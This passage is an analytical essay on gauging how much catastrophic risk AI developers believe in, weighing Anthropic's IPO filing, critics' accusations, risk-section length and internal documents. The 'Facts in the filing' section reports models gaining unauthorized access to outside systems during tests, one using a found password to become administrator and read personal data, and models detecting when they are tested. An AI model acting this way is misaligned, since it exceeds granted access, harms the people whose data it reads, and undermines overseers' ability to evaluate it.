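This is part of Mowshowitz's objection that the filing plays down the danger. He notes that it mentions existential risk only in the passive voice and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary business problem. His description of the wording is persuasive, and the filing is much milder than Amodei's 25 percent. But the wording is less convincing as evidence that Anthropic's leaders are less afraid than they say, because cautious lawyers would probably have written something similar even if the founders were terrified.

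Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI safety, makes a harsher accusation. In a post that DMNews reproduced, he said that Anthropic's leaders publicly warn that self-improving AI could cause extinction, while boasting to prospective investors that their work on it is a "competitive advantage". If so, the company was emphasizing different things to different audiences. But both messages can be sincere, since a technology may be profitable to the company that gets it first and still be dangerous to everyone.

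### Facts in the filing

Anthropic's statements about what has already happened are more informative than its warnings about what could happen. Federal appeals courts have let investors sue companies for describing a risk as hypothetical when it had already come true. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to disclose, as Mills reports, that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

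The company also told investors that its models can sometimes tell when it is testing them, and called this a "significant limitation" on its ability to assess their safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026). Nolan quotes a related warning that the company's ability to measure how well aligned its models are "may decline". These statements don't give a credence either, but leaders who signed them can hardly claim to be sure that their models are safe. They could still think catastrophe very unlikely, because a model that misbehaves in tests is very different from one that could kill everyone.

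The filing is in some ways more useful for the other quantities used to calculate implied credence. Anthropic said the returns on its safety investments were unclear, which suggests its leaders don't have a precise figure for *k*. It also said it believed "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI, which means it expects some of its safety spending to pay for itself. Both statements make it harder to infer Anthropic's beliefs about risk from its budget.

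Even so, nobody in government has confirmed what Anthropic wrote in its filing. The cover carries the legally required statement that the SEC has not passed judgment on the filing's accuracy.

### Counting pages

Several journalists measured Anthropic's warnings by their length. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing, compared with 38 in the filing of more than 250 pages by SpaceX, which owns xAI. These counts alone don't show that Anthropic is more than twice as worried as SpaceX.

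But Musk's public estimate of the risk, 10 to 20 percent, is close to Amodei's. Most of the risks in a prospectus, such as losing staff or failing to pay for computing power, also have nothing to do with catastrophe. The length of a risk section reveals little about how much catastrophic risk a company sees. According to Axios, Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words and Meta's ran to 15,600, but Quantinuum wrote 50,400, although it makes quantum computers, which few people expect to cause a catastrophe.

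SpaceX's filing, dated 20 May 2026, shows more clearly whose beliefs its budget could reflect. Musk will be able to decide any matter that needs shareholder approval, including board elections. If xAI spends little on safety, observers can attribute that to Musk's wishes more confidently than they could at a company where founders, a trust and outside investors share control. They would still have to separate his estimate of the risk from his willingness to accept it, and he has said that he would board a rocket with the same odds.

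### Ranking the evidence

A source is useful if it is hard to fake and bears directly on how likely a developer thinks catastrophe is. The table ranks the sources by both standards together, from most to least useful. The order is a judgment, and a particular document could deserve a higher or lower place.

| Source | How costly it is to falsify | How directly it bears on credence |
|---|---|---|
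| Forecasts that staff write for managers | Costly: the company would make worse decisions | Very directly, if they include probabilities |
| Private journals and emails | Cheap, but the writer often has little reason to lie | Directly if they discuss the risk, though Brockman's published entries are mostly about money and control |
| Spending on safety work with no commercial use | Costly, although a company can mislabel other work | Indirectly: it also depends on the private loss and on how well safety work works |
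| Facts in a prospectus | Costly: investors can sue | Indirectly: they show what leaders knew, not what they concluded |
| Testimony | Moderately costly: perjury is a crime, but hard to prove about motives | Directly if a lawyer asks about the risk |
| Interviews and public estimates | Cheap | Very directly |
| General warnings in a prospectus | Hardly necessary, since a hedged warning is true whatever leaders believe | Hardly at all |

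Spending is weaker evidence of a developer's beliefs about risk than a candid internal forecast, which could include the probability that observers are trying to infer. It is stronger evidence than testimony and interviews because a developer can't spend the same dollar on both safety research and a stronger model, whereas its chief executive can reassure customers about the risk and still alarm senators about it.

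Private documents are much less useful as evidence of their writers' beliefs if the writers expect them to become public. After the trial, any founder who keeps a journal knows that an opponent's lawyer may read it to a jury. Executives may respond by writing less down or by writing memos that would look good in court, so older documents are likely to be more candid than those from 2027.

Outsiders may nevertheless see more of the internal documents. In November 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote, in a post that DMNews reproduced, that California was suing OpenAI for "knowingly building" AI models without safeguards. If the state has to prove what OpenAI knew, its lawyers will have good reason to demand any risk estimates that OpenAI's staff gave the company's leaders.
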